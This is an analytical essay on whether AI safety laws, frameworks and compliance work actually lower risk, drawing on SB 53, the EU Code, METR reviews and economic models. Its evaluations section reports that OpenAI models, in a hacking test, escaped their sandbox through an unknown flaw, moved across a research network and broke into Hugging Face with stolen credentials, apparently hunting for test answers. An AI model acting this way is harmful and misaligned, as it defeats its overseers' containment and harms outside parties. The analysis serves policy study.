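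Companies also keep quiet for reasons unrelated to lawsuits. Bad test results can put off customers and attract unwelcome attention, and Ramakrishnan himself attributes much of the problem to market pressure. The change that lawyers described after the Capital One ruling is some of the best evidence that liability has an effect of its own, because hacked companies had as much reason to fear bad publicity before the ruling as after it. Nobody has comparable evidence about frontier developers. If they keep quiet mainly to protect sales, shielding their findings from lawsuits would do little to make them disclose more.

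## Does compliance work lower risk or only produce documents?

Lawyers may persuade AI companies not to write down some findings, but laws and lawsuits also lead those companies to publish a lot, including safety frameworks, reports on new models, notices of incidents and new rules for teenagers. Some of this work has exposed mistakes, but nobody has shown that it makes a catastrophe less likely. The clearest measured improvement is in how ChatGPT answers people who talk about suicide, which is a much narrower problem.

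### How a policy comes to count as compliance

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how employers responded to the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, which summarizes her 1992 article on the subject, notes that the Act banned job discrimination but didn't clearly define it. Employers had to decide for themselves what obeying it meant.

In Edelman's theory, employers first set up visible measures, such as equal opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures. These spread among employers until they were normal. Employers' lawyers then cited them in court, and judges came to treat them as evidence that an employer hadn't discriminated, although none of the civil rights statutes explicitly required them. Edelman called this process legal endogeneity, because part of the law's meaning comes from the organisations it is supposed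 to control.

Suppose a company passes over a woman for promotion, she sues, and the company shows the judge its grievance procedure. A careful judge would ask how many complaints had ever succeeded, while a deferential one would treat the procedure itself as evidence that the company had treated her fairly.

In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) looked for this kind of deference in a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999, and found that it became more common over the period. Judges were most likely to defer when the employee had little clout and when the case turned on something nobody could observe directly, such as the employer's intentions.

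*When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015), a later analysis of the same data, found that employers were much more likely to win when judges relied on a policy or office without examining whether it worked. The difference was especially large in opinions by liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees more. This doesn't prove that the judges' deference changed the results. Some of these employers may have been innocent, and a judge who already thought an employee's case was weak might have mentioned the grievance procedure as one more reason to reject it.

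A policy also stops being evidence of good conduct once everyone has it. Suppose half of all employers treat their staff fairly, and 80% of the fair ones have a grievance procedure but only 20% of the unfair ones do. An employer with a procedure then has an 80% chance of being fair. Once every employer has a procedure, that chance falls to 50%, the same as for employers overall, so a judge who still relies on the procedure learns nothing about whether an employer is fair.

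Some structures did help employees. Krieger and colleagues cite research by Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, who found that the number of women and minorities in management rose under agreements that held employers to goals and timetables. Diversity training, diversity evaluations and networking programmes did little to raise it.

A court deciding whether an AI developer took reasonable care will face much the same problem as those judges. It can easily see that the developer had a long safety framework and a committee that approved the release, but not how likely the model was to cause a disaster. SB 53 requires every large developer to publish a framework, so having one no longer distinguishes careful developers from careless ones. We don't yet know whether courts will defer to frameworks anyway. *Garcia*, the suit against Character.AI, settled before a jury could consider what the company had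 done to protect its users.

### Safety work in industry

Rae and Provan (2019), who study workplace accidents, draw a similar distinction in *Safety work versus the safety of work*. They use "safety work" for activities whose main purpose is to manage safety, and "the safety of work" for the prevention of injury. They argue that safety work is primarily a performance. It may help prevent injuries, but people often do it for other purposes.

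They divide safety work into four kinds, which also apply to the company whose model finds software flaws. Social safety work affirms that people value safety, as when the chief executive gives a speech about it. Demonstrated safety work proves safety to outsiders, for example through a signed report from the specialists who attacked the model. Administrative safety work includes a rule that two managers must approve every release. Physical safety work changes the thing that could hurt someone, as when the company closes the gaps that the specialists found.

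Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019), in *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, studied how safety professionals spend their working days. The professionals concentrated on social, demonstrated and administrative safety work. They had difficulty doing physical safety work in their organisations, where line managers' goals took priority over their advice. They often could not say what a particular task was meant to achieve.

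Administrative work can still reduce risk. A rule that workers must cut the power before opening a machine, for example, saves lives. AI safety teams may also spend more time building safeguards than these professionals do, because many of their members are engineers. But we can't judge whether the work made anyone safer by counting policies, tests or staff. We need to know whether it changed the model, who could use it, or when the company released it.

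### What AI companies did before and after

Much of what AI law now requires was already common practice at the leading developers.

| Type of work | Before the law or lawsuit | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs in 2023, and Google DeepMind in 2024 | In January 2026, California made it illegal for large developers to break their own frameworks |
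| Model reports | Leading developers published them for most major models | California and the EU now require certain contents, and California bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk |
| Evaluations | Developers tested their own models and let outsiders test some of them | The EU requires evaluations of models with systemic risk |
| Incident reports | Developers chose what to disclose | California and the EU require reports of some serious incidents |
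| Protections for minors | Chatbots had minimum ages and general content filters | Companies added parental controls and limits on teenagers' chats after families sued |

It is much harder to find out whether any of these changes lowered risk.

### Are safety frameworks specific, and do companies keep to them?

A framework can lower risk if it commits a developer to add safeguards or stop work before the developer knows how much that will cost. This works only if the commitments are specific. In 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues at the safety group SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria and gave them scores from 8% to 35%. Companies generally didn't put a number on how much risk they would accept, or say which capabilities would make them pause development. The criteria came from other dangerous industries, and nobody has tested whether AI companies with higher scores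 cause less harm.

Some AI companies have since weakened their commitments. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the latest AI Safety Index, in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute assessed nine companies. The institute found that four of them (Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic) had weakened or dropped earlier promises to stop development near certain red lines.

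SB 53 may have encouraged this, since a developer that can be fined for breaking a promise has a reason to promise less. But that is only an inference from the incentives, and developers also have a commercial reason to drop such promises, because a company that pauses alone falls behind its competitors.

The first prominent accusation that a developer had broken SB 53 came about a month after the law took effect. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February and the first it rated as a "high" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's framework called for extra safeguards on such models, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI didn't appear to have put those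 safeguards in place before the release.

OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods. It had explained this reading in the safety report published with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI believed the model lacked that ability, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it and relied on substitute tests.

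Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear wording before the release. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation, so the breach remains an allegation.

The dispute is good evidence that outsiders can check a published promise. Before 2026, OpenAI would have risked only its reputation by breaking this one. The dispute also shows the danger of vague promises, because OpenAI wrote the framework and then released its own interpretation of it with the product. If the attorney general accepted that interpretation, other developers would learn that ambiguous wording protects them. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the missing safeguards would have prevented any harm.

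### What outside reviewers found in Anthropic's reports

Reports are easier to trust if someone with access to the evidence checks them. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has repeatedly checked Anthropic's reports. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) came out two months before SB 53 took effect, so the law can't be the only reason for these reviews.

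These reviews have found errors. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but thought the evidence in the report didn't support it. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR criticised the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also pointed out that AI could speed up research dangerously before it could do all the work itself. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

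By August the speed-up had become the main issue. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's next risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR could read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

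METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the indicators in the private report. The public version described the speed-up only as less than two, so readers couldn't tell whether it was closer to 1.97 or 1.2. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

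Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the acceleration threshold. Five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones. METR's review may have prompted the announcement, but Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, which gave it a strong legal reason to disclose such information.

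METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, but they still have to trust METR for much of the conclusion.

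Anthropic said it redacted the details because they could help other AI developers move faster. This reason is commercial, with some bearing on safety, and nothing suggests the company was trying to avoid lawsuits. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

The reviews also differed greatly in depth. For the one in November, METR spent more than two months examining the scores of unreleased models and interviewing staff, though it didn't try the models itself. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covered another part of the August report, relied only on Anthropic's internal version of that report. Anthropic could have vetoed this second review or redacted any part of it, though it did neither. A company could truthfully call either one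 an outside review.

### Did the reports make anyone safer?

The August report also disclosed a serious failure in the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping people build biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters didn't cover contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. Anyone who read Anthropic's policies during those eleven months would have believed the safeguard was in place, though it didn't apply to one large group of users.

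The disclosure came four months after that period ended, so publishing it can't have fixed the problem. Preparing the report could still have helped if it led staff to check their safeguards. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz starts out sceptical of these documents but changes his mind because Anthropic voluntarily disclosed a lot of information, some of it alarming.

Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (AI systems acting against their developers' intentions) in high-stakes settings from very low in February to low in August. The models had become more capable, and the risk might have risen further without the compliance work, so the increase doesn't show that the work failed. To measure the work's effect, we would need to compare Anthropic with a similar developer that didn't do it, much as Frakes and Gruber compared patients who could sue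 with patients who couldn't. With so few frontier developers, nobody has found a good comparison.

### Evaluations that went wrong

An evaluation lowers risk only if somebody acts on the result. A developer who finds a flaw might fix it or only describe it in a report, and would count as having evaluated the model in either case.

An evaluation can also be dangerous. According to KQED, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop the models from carrying out attacks, and had put them in an isolated environment whose only link to the internet was a service for downloading software. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service, moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face with the help of stolen credentials.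 OpenAI believes they were looking for the answers to the test.

A developer might run such a test because the law requires evaluations, customers want the results, or engineers need to know what the model can do. We don't know which reason mattered most to OpenAI, so we can't blame the law for the break-in. But the case shows that legally requiring more tests could increase risk if companies don't also secure their test environments. OpenAI said it needed stronger safeguards during evaluations and better monitoring. If it made those changes, the accident may have improved safety more than the test result did.

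Some outside testing is done for reasons other than legal duties. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents used inside companies might act against their developers' wishes. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. The pilot fills a gap in the law. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, the legislature amended SB 53 so that developers don't have to publish their risk assessments of models they use internally. They only have to give the state a confidential summary.

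### Why counting incident reports can mislead

According to KQED, California's reporting duty didn't cover the Hugging Face break-in because nobody was hurt and the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The legislature had narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. OpenAI disclosed the break-in anyway, a few days after Hugging Face announced that someone had attacked it. OpenAI may have wanted to help, but it probably also knew the attack would be hard to keep secret.

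When KQED reported on the case, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed that a model had escaped its test environment. Their competitors may have better security, have failed to notice escapes, or have kept quiet about them. Ranking developers by disclosed incidents would put OpenAI and Anthropic last, even though they were the most open about escapes.

Incident reports can reduce risk if other developers learn from them and fix the same weakness. But California's reports go to a state office, which will publish only anonymised annual summaries, as Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) explains. The first is due in 2027. A summary might reveal a common problem, but an engineer at another company may need to know exactly how a model escaped. If the total number of reports falls, readers won't know whether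 developers had fewer incidents or decided that fewer of them had to be reported.

### Protections for teenagers after the lawsuits

Lawsuits over teenagers' deaths have led to more visible changes in products. The parents in *Raine* sued OpenAI in August 2025, and the company launched parental controls for ChatGPT about a month later. Parents who link their account to their child's can set hours when the chatbot is unavailable and switch off some features. They can also get an alert if OpenAI's systems detect signs that the child may be planning self-harm. Character.AI went further and banned open-ended chats for users under 18.

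The timing suggests that the suit at least sped up OpenAI's work. A lawsuit like this also brings terrible publicity, and employees who read about a child's death may want to prevent another one whether or not the company is liable. So the controls can fairly be called a response to the case, but not a purely defensive one.

OpenAI has also measured a change in its chatbot's behaviour, which a new policy document alone cannot show. In October 2025 it tested two versions of GPT-5, then its main model, on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. The older version answered as OpenAI wanted 77% of the time and the newer one 91%, so the share of unsatisfactory answers fell by about three fifths, from 23% to 9%.

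However, OpenAI chose the conversations, decided what counted as a good answer and used an automated system to grade the results. The conversations were deliberately hard, so the figures don't show how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use. They also cover users of all ages. The improvement on the test might have prevented deaths, but OpenAI hasn't shown that it did.

We know even less about the other protections. Parental controls don't help a teenager whose parents never link the accounts, and teenagers who lie convincingly about their age can get around Character.AI's ban. Some teenagers may have moved from Character.AI to a less careful chatbot, while others may have spent the time with friends. A useful study would compare how teenagers fared before and after the ban, including those who switched to other products. Medical researchers needed enormous numbers of patients to look for effects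 on rare harms, and researchers studying suicides linked to chatbots would also need very large samples.

### Can safety work help a company avoid oversight?

Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies use safety practices to influence the law as well as to obey it. One way is to move an activity outside a law's scope. For example, a messaging company that encrypts messages so that it can't read them protects its users' privacy, but also avoids the expense of searching those messages for the police.

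Another way is to steer future laws towards the industry's own standards. In 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the science of AI evaluation was so new that legislators shouldn't be too prescriptive too early. OpenAI had made a similar point about "nascent" evaluations the year before. Yew and Judge think that such arguments make companies the main authorities on what counts as safe and make self-regulation look adequate. In *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, Hersey (2025) reports that leading developers voluntarily share models with British and American testing bodies, and sees this as part of an effort to avoid strict rules.

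A company can have a selfish reason for saying something true. AI evaluation really is immature, as METR's criticism of Anthropic's survey and OpenAI's trouble measuring its model's independence illustrate. Yew and Judge argue that people who judge a safety practice only by how a company describes it may overlook what else it does for the company. They don't claim that such practices are necessarily ineffective.

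A company's support for regulation can be as hard to interpret as its opposition. In August 2026, OpenAI called for California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. One expert told Fortune (2026) that this might be partly an attempt to prevent a catastrophe, but could also hinder OpenAI's competitors. OpenAI also had a reason to look responsible, since the Hugging Face break-in had happened a month earlier. If a company can support or oppose a law out of self-interest, its position is weak evidence of whether the law works.

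Even a framework that a company adopted mainly for show can become hard to ignore. Once it is public, employees can quote it to their managers, and critics can compare it with what the company does, as the Midas Project did with OpenAI's framework and Cotra did with Anthropic's. The employment research suggests that such pressure is most likely to work when a policy sets a definite goal and someone can hold the organisation to it. Anthropic's factor of two was definite enough for METR to check, whereas a promise to monitor acceleration "carefully" would have been much harder to check.

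Employees can notice a broken promise more easily than outsiders, because they can see what a company redacts. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage AI risks if they report violations of the law or specific and substantial dangers to the public. According to Skadden, large developers must also provide an anonymous way to report concerns internally and give monthly updates to the person who made the report. If an employee alleges retaliation, the burden of proof shifts to the employer. But the legislature removed contractors from these protections before passing the law, so they don't cover outside specialists whom a developer hires to attack its model.

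## Does compliance draw safety effort away from the worst hazards?

Compliance work can reduce one risk and still leave people worse off if it takes staff away from a more serious one. Economic theory predicts when this should happen. The evidence that it has happened at AI companies is limited, and some of it suggests that the law directs effort towards serious hazards that companies had neglected.

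### Why people do the work that gets measured

Around 1990, Americans were arguing about whether to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters thought this would make teachers work harder, while critics thought teachers would neglect whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity and creative thinking. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) presents a model that shows when the critics are right.

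An employer pays a worker α₁ for each unit of effort on one task and α₂ for each unit on a second. The worker adds effort to each task until the extra pay only just makes up for the extra effort. If effort on one task doesn't make the other harder, raising α₁ increases effort on the first task and leaves the second unchanged. If the tasks compete for the same hours, raising α₁ also takes hours away from the second task. In the extreme case, where the worker cares only about total hours, the worker spends all of them on whichever task pays more.

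An employer who can't measure the second task well could still pay for it using a poor measure. *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (Holmstrom, 2018) explains that the employer can also get more of it by paying less for the task that is easy to measure. If the second task is essential and nobody can measure it at all, the best policy may be a fixed wage with no bonus for either task, as long as people will do some of both without one.

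Under AI law, the regulator is in the employer's position and the company is in the worker's. A regulator can check whether a developer tested its model for help with biological weapons and filed the results. It would have a much harder time judging whether the developer's researchers had made progress in understanding why models deceive people.

### A team of ten

In an invented example, a developer employs ten safety researchers at $1 million a year each. Some run documented tests for a hazard that the law lists. The others do open-ended research on a hazard that nobody understands well. With d people on tests and r on research, the company gains, in millions of dollars a year,

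a ln d + b ln r,

where a and b are how much the company values each kind of work. The natural logarithm, ln, makes each extra person worth less than the one before. One more person is worth about a/d on tests and b/r on research, so the company divides the team to make these equal. Before the law, a is 4 and b is 6. Four people run tests, six do research, and one more person on either task would be worth about the $1 million they cost.

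A new legal duty then makes documented tests more valuable to the company, because they protect it from fines and lawsuits, and *a* rises to 9. If the company can't hire, it moves two people from research to tests. An extra person is then worth $1.5 million on either task, so the company would like a bigger team. If it can hire at $1 million per person, it adds five people to the tests and leaves research unchanged. But if competition for specialists raises the cost of each team member, new or existing, to $1.2 million, the team grows by only two and a half posts, and research still loses one.

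| | People on tests | People on research | Change in harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the duty | 4 | 6 | – |
| After, with no hiring | 6 | 4 | −$24 million |
| After, with hiring at $1.2 million each | 7.5 | 5 | −$2 million |
| After, with hiring at $1 million each | 9 | 6 | +$16 million |

The last column assumes that the poorly understood hazard is the worse one, so that the tests prevent 20 ln d of harm and the research prevents 80 ln r. If the listed hazard were worse and the 20 and 80 were swapped, moving two people to tests would prevent $24 million more harm. To show displacement, we therefore need to know which hazard was worse, as well as whether the law moved staff.

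Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. A researcher who doesn't have to file test reports can't neglect research to finish them. But a manager with a fixed budget still has to decide how many of each kind of worker to hire, and the same problem can return there.

The example also assumes that tests and research only compete. A documented test might reveal strange behaviour that gives the researchers something new to study, so more testing could make research more productive.

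### Do the laws name the right hazards?

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) calls the four hazards in the EU's Code of Practice a mandatory floor. The Code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), gives examples of other hazards to consider, including risks to privacy, public mental health and animal welfare, and the concentration of power.

California put a shorter list in SB 53. A catastrophic risk must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escapes the control of its developer or user, or commits a cyberattack or serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight". A cyberattack may therefore fall outside the list if a criminal steers the model through every step. The harm must also come from a single incident, which excludes slow damage such as mass unemployment.

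We can compare these lists with the views of 272 experts surveyed in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). The experts rated 24 risks over three rounds, and between rounds they could see one another's reasons and change their answers.

| Hazard | EU Code of Practice | SB 53 | Among the experts' five most severe? |
|---|---|---|---|
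| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | One of the four | Yes | Yes, combined with cyberattacks |
| Cyberattacks | One of the four | Only without meaningful human oversight | Yes, combined with weapons |
| Loss of control | One of the four | Yes | Partly, under "dangerous capabilities" |
| Manipulation and false information | Manipulation is one of the four | No | Yes, as false information |
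| Concentration of power | Only as a further example | No | Yes |
| Competition between developers | No | No | Yes |

The overlap is considerable. The experts gave dangerous capabilities, such as deception and weapons design, the highest average severity rating, tied with competition between developers. They estimated a 21.5% chance that dangerous capabilities would cause a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as usual. Losses of $100 billion were enough to count as a catastrophe, so the figure is less alarming than it sounds, but it still suggests that the laws aren't directing companies towards trivial hazards.

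The gaps are mostly hazards that are hard to test for. A developer can test whether its model will help someone write malware, but it can't learn from testing a single model whether competition is making the whole industry careless. A company could comply fully with both laws and do nothing about the effects of competition.

The panel was also a broad mix of experts, who may not rank hazards as developers' own researchers would. Anthropic's choice of hazards gives some idea of one developer's priorities. In February 2026, the company rewrote its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and added a category for "high-stakes sabotage", in which a model with access to sensitive systems interferes with how the company trains or uses later models. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company also removed radiological and nuclear risks, along with references to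 cyber operations, without explaining why.

The Code, which Anthropic has signed, still requires it to assess all of these. Williams and Freund think Anthropic may have decided that the hazards it removed were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. If it was right, the Code makes it spend time on lesser hazards. But five months later, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three outside organisations, so cyberattacks seem like a hazard the law should require companies to assess. Anthropic may also have kept working on the hazards it removed from its policy.

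The law may also be slower to adapt to a new danger than a company's own policy. Anthropic's policy had reached version 3.4 by July 2026. SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates every year to the law's definitions of frontier models and developers, but not to its list of catastrophic risks. If researchers discovered a new hazard, SB 53 would keep directing attention to the old ones until the legislature amended it. The Code adapts more easily because signatories have to look for hazards beyond the four.

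### What developers test

Before the EU's rules applied, tests were already concentrated on what is easy to measure. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) sorted roughly 200,000 questions from public AI benchmarks by the Code's four hazards. Harmful manipulation accounted for 88.2%, almost entirely because the paper counted questions about false statements and bias as tests of manipulation. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks accounted for 1.7%, cyberattacks for 0.8% and loss of control for 0.4%.

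A count of questions is a poor measure of effort. One test in which an agent spends hours trying to break into a network may take more work than a thousand multiple-choice questions about stereotypes. Developers also run private tests that no public benchmark includes. Still, public benchmarks hardly covered three of the Code's four hazards, which is a reason not to assume that people would spend their time on the gravest hazards if they had no legal duties.

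In places, developers' recent reports go beyond the hazards on the legal lists. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, the one METR reviewed, had a section on AI that automates research and development. SB 53 doesn't name that hazard, and the Code mentions it only as a possible source of other risks, mainly loss of control. Legal duties evidently didn't stop Anthropic from covering the hazard, but we can't tell whether it would have assigned more people to it without those duties.

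### What Anthropic learned from fixed commitments

Anthropic's rewrite of its policy also shows how fixed commitments can direct a company's safety work. The policy was voluntary, so the rewrite is evidence about commitments in general and only indirectly about law.

The original 2023 policy consisted of conditional promises. For example, if a model became capable enough to help with dangerous weapons, Anthropic would have to put stricter safeguards in place. Anthropic (2026) says these promises worked as a "forcing function". To meet its own standard for chemical and biological weapons, the company developed increasingly accurate filters for users' requests and the model's answers, and it activated the stricter safeguards in May 2025. Even though the target was clear, the filters missed contractors' chats for most of the following year.

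Anthropic doesn't say that this work took staff away from worse hazards. Its main complaint is that the thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models began to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these results didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

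Williams and Freund describe a more worrying effect. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause in development, which gave Anthropic a reason not to declare it. In Holmstrom's model, a worker can similarly improve the measured result without doing the work the employer wants. His example is the American bank Wells Fargo, where some managers under pressure to meet sales targets opened accounts customers hadn't asked for. Neither Anthropic nor Williams and Freund say that the company misreported a model's abilities. But if a voluntary threshold can create this temptation, a legal one could too.

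The new policy includes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. The goals aren't binding, and Anthropic will grade its own progress. One goal is to start "moonshot" research projects on information security. Under a strict deadline, Anthropic might well have chosen more predictable work instead. In terms of the multitask model, Anthropic replaced strong incentives on a few tasks with weaker incentives on many.

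Weaker incentives may also reduce the total amount of safety work. Anthropic no longer implies that it will pause if it can't keep risks acceptable. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz says this abandons a commitment not to proceed when that would be dangerous. Williams and Freund were also critical at first, but came to think that an honest policy was better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. They suggest that Anthropic could commit to a minimum level of staff or spending for the goals in its roadmap.

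### Staff, time and money

Paz (2025) argues in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* that compliance can increase while harm moves to places where regulators aren't looking. His argument is based on how complex systems tend to respond to rules, and could apply to almost any regulated industry. To test it at an AI company, we would want to know how many people worked on each hazard before and after a law took effect. None of the figures discussed here allows that comparison. Anthropic's account of its policy describes what the company built, but not how many people built it or what they would otherwise have done.

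The experiment by Lee and colleagues comes closest to answering this question, because reading about a proposed law changed how managers planned to divide their AI budgets. But those managers worked outside the AI industry and only described their plans.

The Code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, so we can roughly estimate how much time it might take. If a developer assigned three people to each of the four hazards for 20 days, the work would take 240 person-days, or about a year of one person's time. Doing this for three new models a year would require about three full-time people. That would be a serious loss to other research in a team of ten, but would hardly matter in a team of 200. The estimate leaves out the paperwork, which might take longer than the tests.

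The Code limits some of this repetition by allowing a developer to do less for a new model that is no more capable or dangerous than one it has already assessed. But this exemption will often not apply to the frontier models that matter most, because developers release them for their greater capability.

### How the law can add to safety work

A legal duty can also bring a safety team resources it wouldn't otherwise get. Companies that sign the Code's safety chapter promise to give "appropriate resources" to the people who manage systemic risks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. The chapter also requires them to give evaluators enough time, staff, engineering support and computing power. A head of safety who has been refused more computing power can now cite this requirement.

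These promises protect some safety work better than others. The detailed requirements on time and staff apply to evaluations, which are already easier to document. The broader promise of "appropriate" resources could cover open-ended research, but the company decides how much is appropriate. The Code calls for evaluators with qualifications such as a relevant doctorate or three years' experience, and a company would likely want the same people for open-ended research. If such people are scarce, a bigger budget may only raise their pay.

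The law can also make companies address hazards they might otherwise neglect. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one developer's framework for leaving out loss of control and automated AI research without justification, although it covered cyberattacks and weapons. A company that signs the Code's safety chapter can't leave out loss of control. SB 53 likewise requires large developers to explain how they manage the risk that models they use internally will get around human oversight, a risk few customers would ask about.

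This matters most at companies that were doing little safety work. In the example of the team of ten, the duty took people away from existing research, but a developer with nobody working on either hazard would have no such research to interrupt. The California legislature gave a similar reason for SB 53, finding that "not all developers" reported enough to protect the public.

The Code has less influence on such companies because signing is voluntary. *GPAI Signatory Taskforce*, an item in a newsletter on the AI Act, reports 29 signatories. They include xAI, which signed only the safety chapter, but not Meta, which still has to comply with the Act in other ways.

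### Law, deadlines and competition

Safety researchers can lose time for reasons unrelated to the law. Holmstrom mentions the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, where BP had encouraged its exploration staff to be more aggressive. Successful exploration was easy to measure and careful maintenance wasn't, so pressure for results probably reduced safety. An AI company that rewards its staff for launching products on time could have the same problem even if it did no compliance work. The parents in *Raine* allege something similar, that OpenAI rushed its safety tests.

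Fashion can also misdirect effort. *Expert Survey* (2025), which asked researchers to rate 105 areas of AI reliability and security work, warns that attention and money may go to the most visible laboratories and popular approaches instead of less publicised work that would achieve more.

The same example may help distinguish a legal cause from a commercial one. Suppose there is no new law, but the company moves three of its ten safety researchers to a product launch. If the remaining seven divide their time as before, staffing for tests falls from 4 people to the equivalent of 2.8, and staffing for research falls from 6 to 4.2. A launch therefore reduces both kinds of work, whereas a legal duty reduces research and increases tests.

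If the law and the launch coincide, 4.2 people run tests and only 2.8 do research. The launch alone would have reduced research almost as much, though the company might blame the law. Without the law, the launch would also have reduced the number of people running tests to 2.8.

To use this method on a real company, an investigator would need staff records for each hazard and would have to check whether researchers returned to their old work after the launch. Without such records, companies' own statements are the clearest evidence about causes. Anthropic blamed competition for much of the change to its policy. It argued that if it slowed down to add safeguards and its rivals didn't, it would fall behind and less responsible developers could take the lead. It also complained that governments had moved too slowly on AI safety. A company that has just weakened a promise has an obvious reason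 to blame others, but Anthropic did not blame the burden of complying with new laws, though it could have.

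## How could AI law keep useful caution and cut the waste?

Making unclear law clearer is the obvious remedy, but it has costs too. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow argued that a rule costs more to write than a standard, because officials have to work out in advance what people should do. A standard costs more to apply, because everyone who must obey it needs advice about what it means, and courts have to decide what it required in each case. Rules are therefore better value for situations that come up often.

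Whether a detailed rule for frontier AI saves money depends on how long it stays useful as well as how often it applies. Suppose a detailed rule on testing would cost the government $5 million more to write than a duty to test "reasonably", but the vaguer duty would cost an extra $100,000 in advice and argument for each new model. The rule would recover its extra cost after 50 models, which would take two years if developers release 25 models a year. If its tests are out of date after one year, the vaguer duty is cheaper.

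Officials can also start with a standard and replace it with a rule once they know more. Raskolnikov describes an American law that took away tax advantages from companies that moved abroad, unless they had "substantial business activities" in their new country. Officials first published a list of factors, with examples and a safe harbour. They later dropped the examples, and finally replaced the list with a rule requiring 25% of the company's staff, pay, assets and income to be in that country. This took ten years and three attempts, which would be far too slow for AI.

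### What vagueness is good for

A single clear rule treats all companies alike, even if some can prevent harm much more cheaply than others. Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci (2024), in *Differentiation through Legal Uncertainty*, show that a vague standard can do better.

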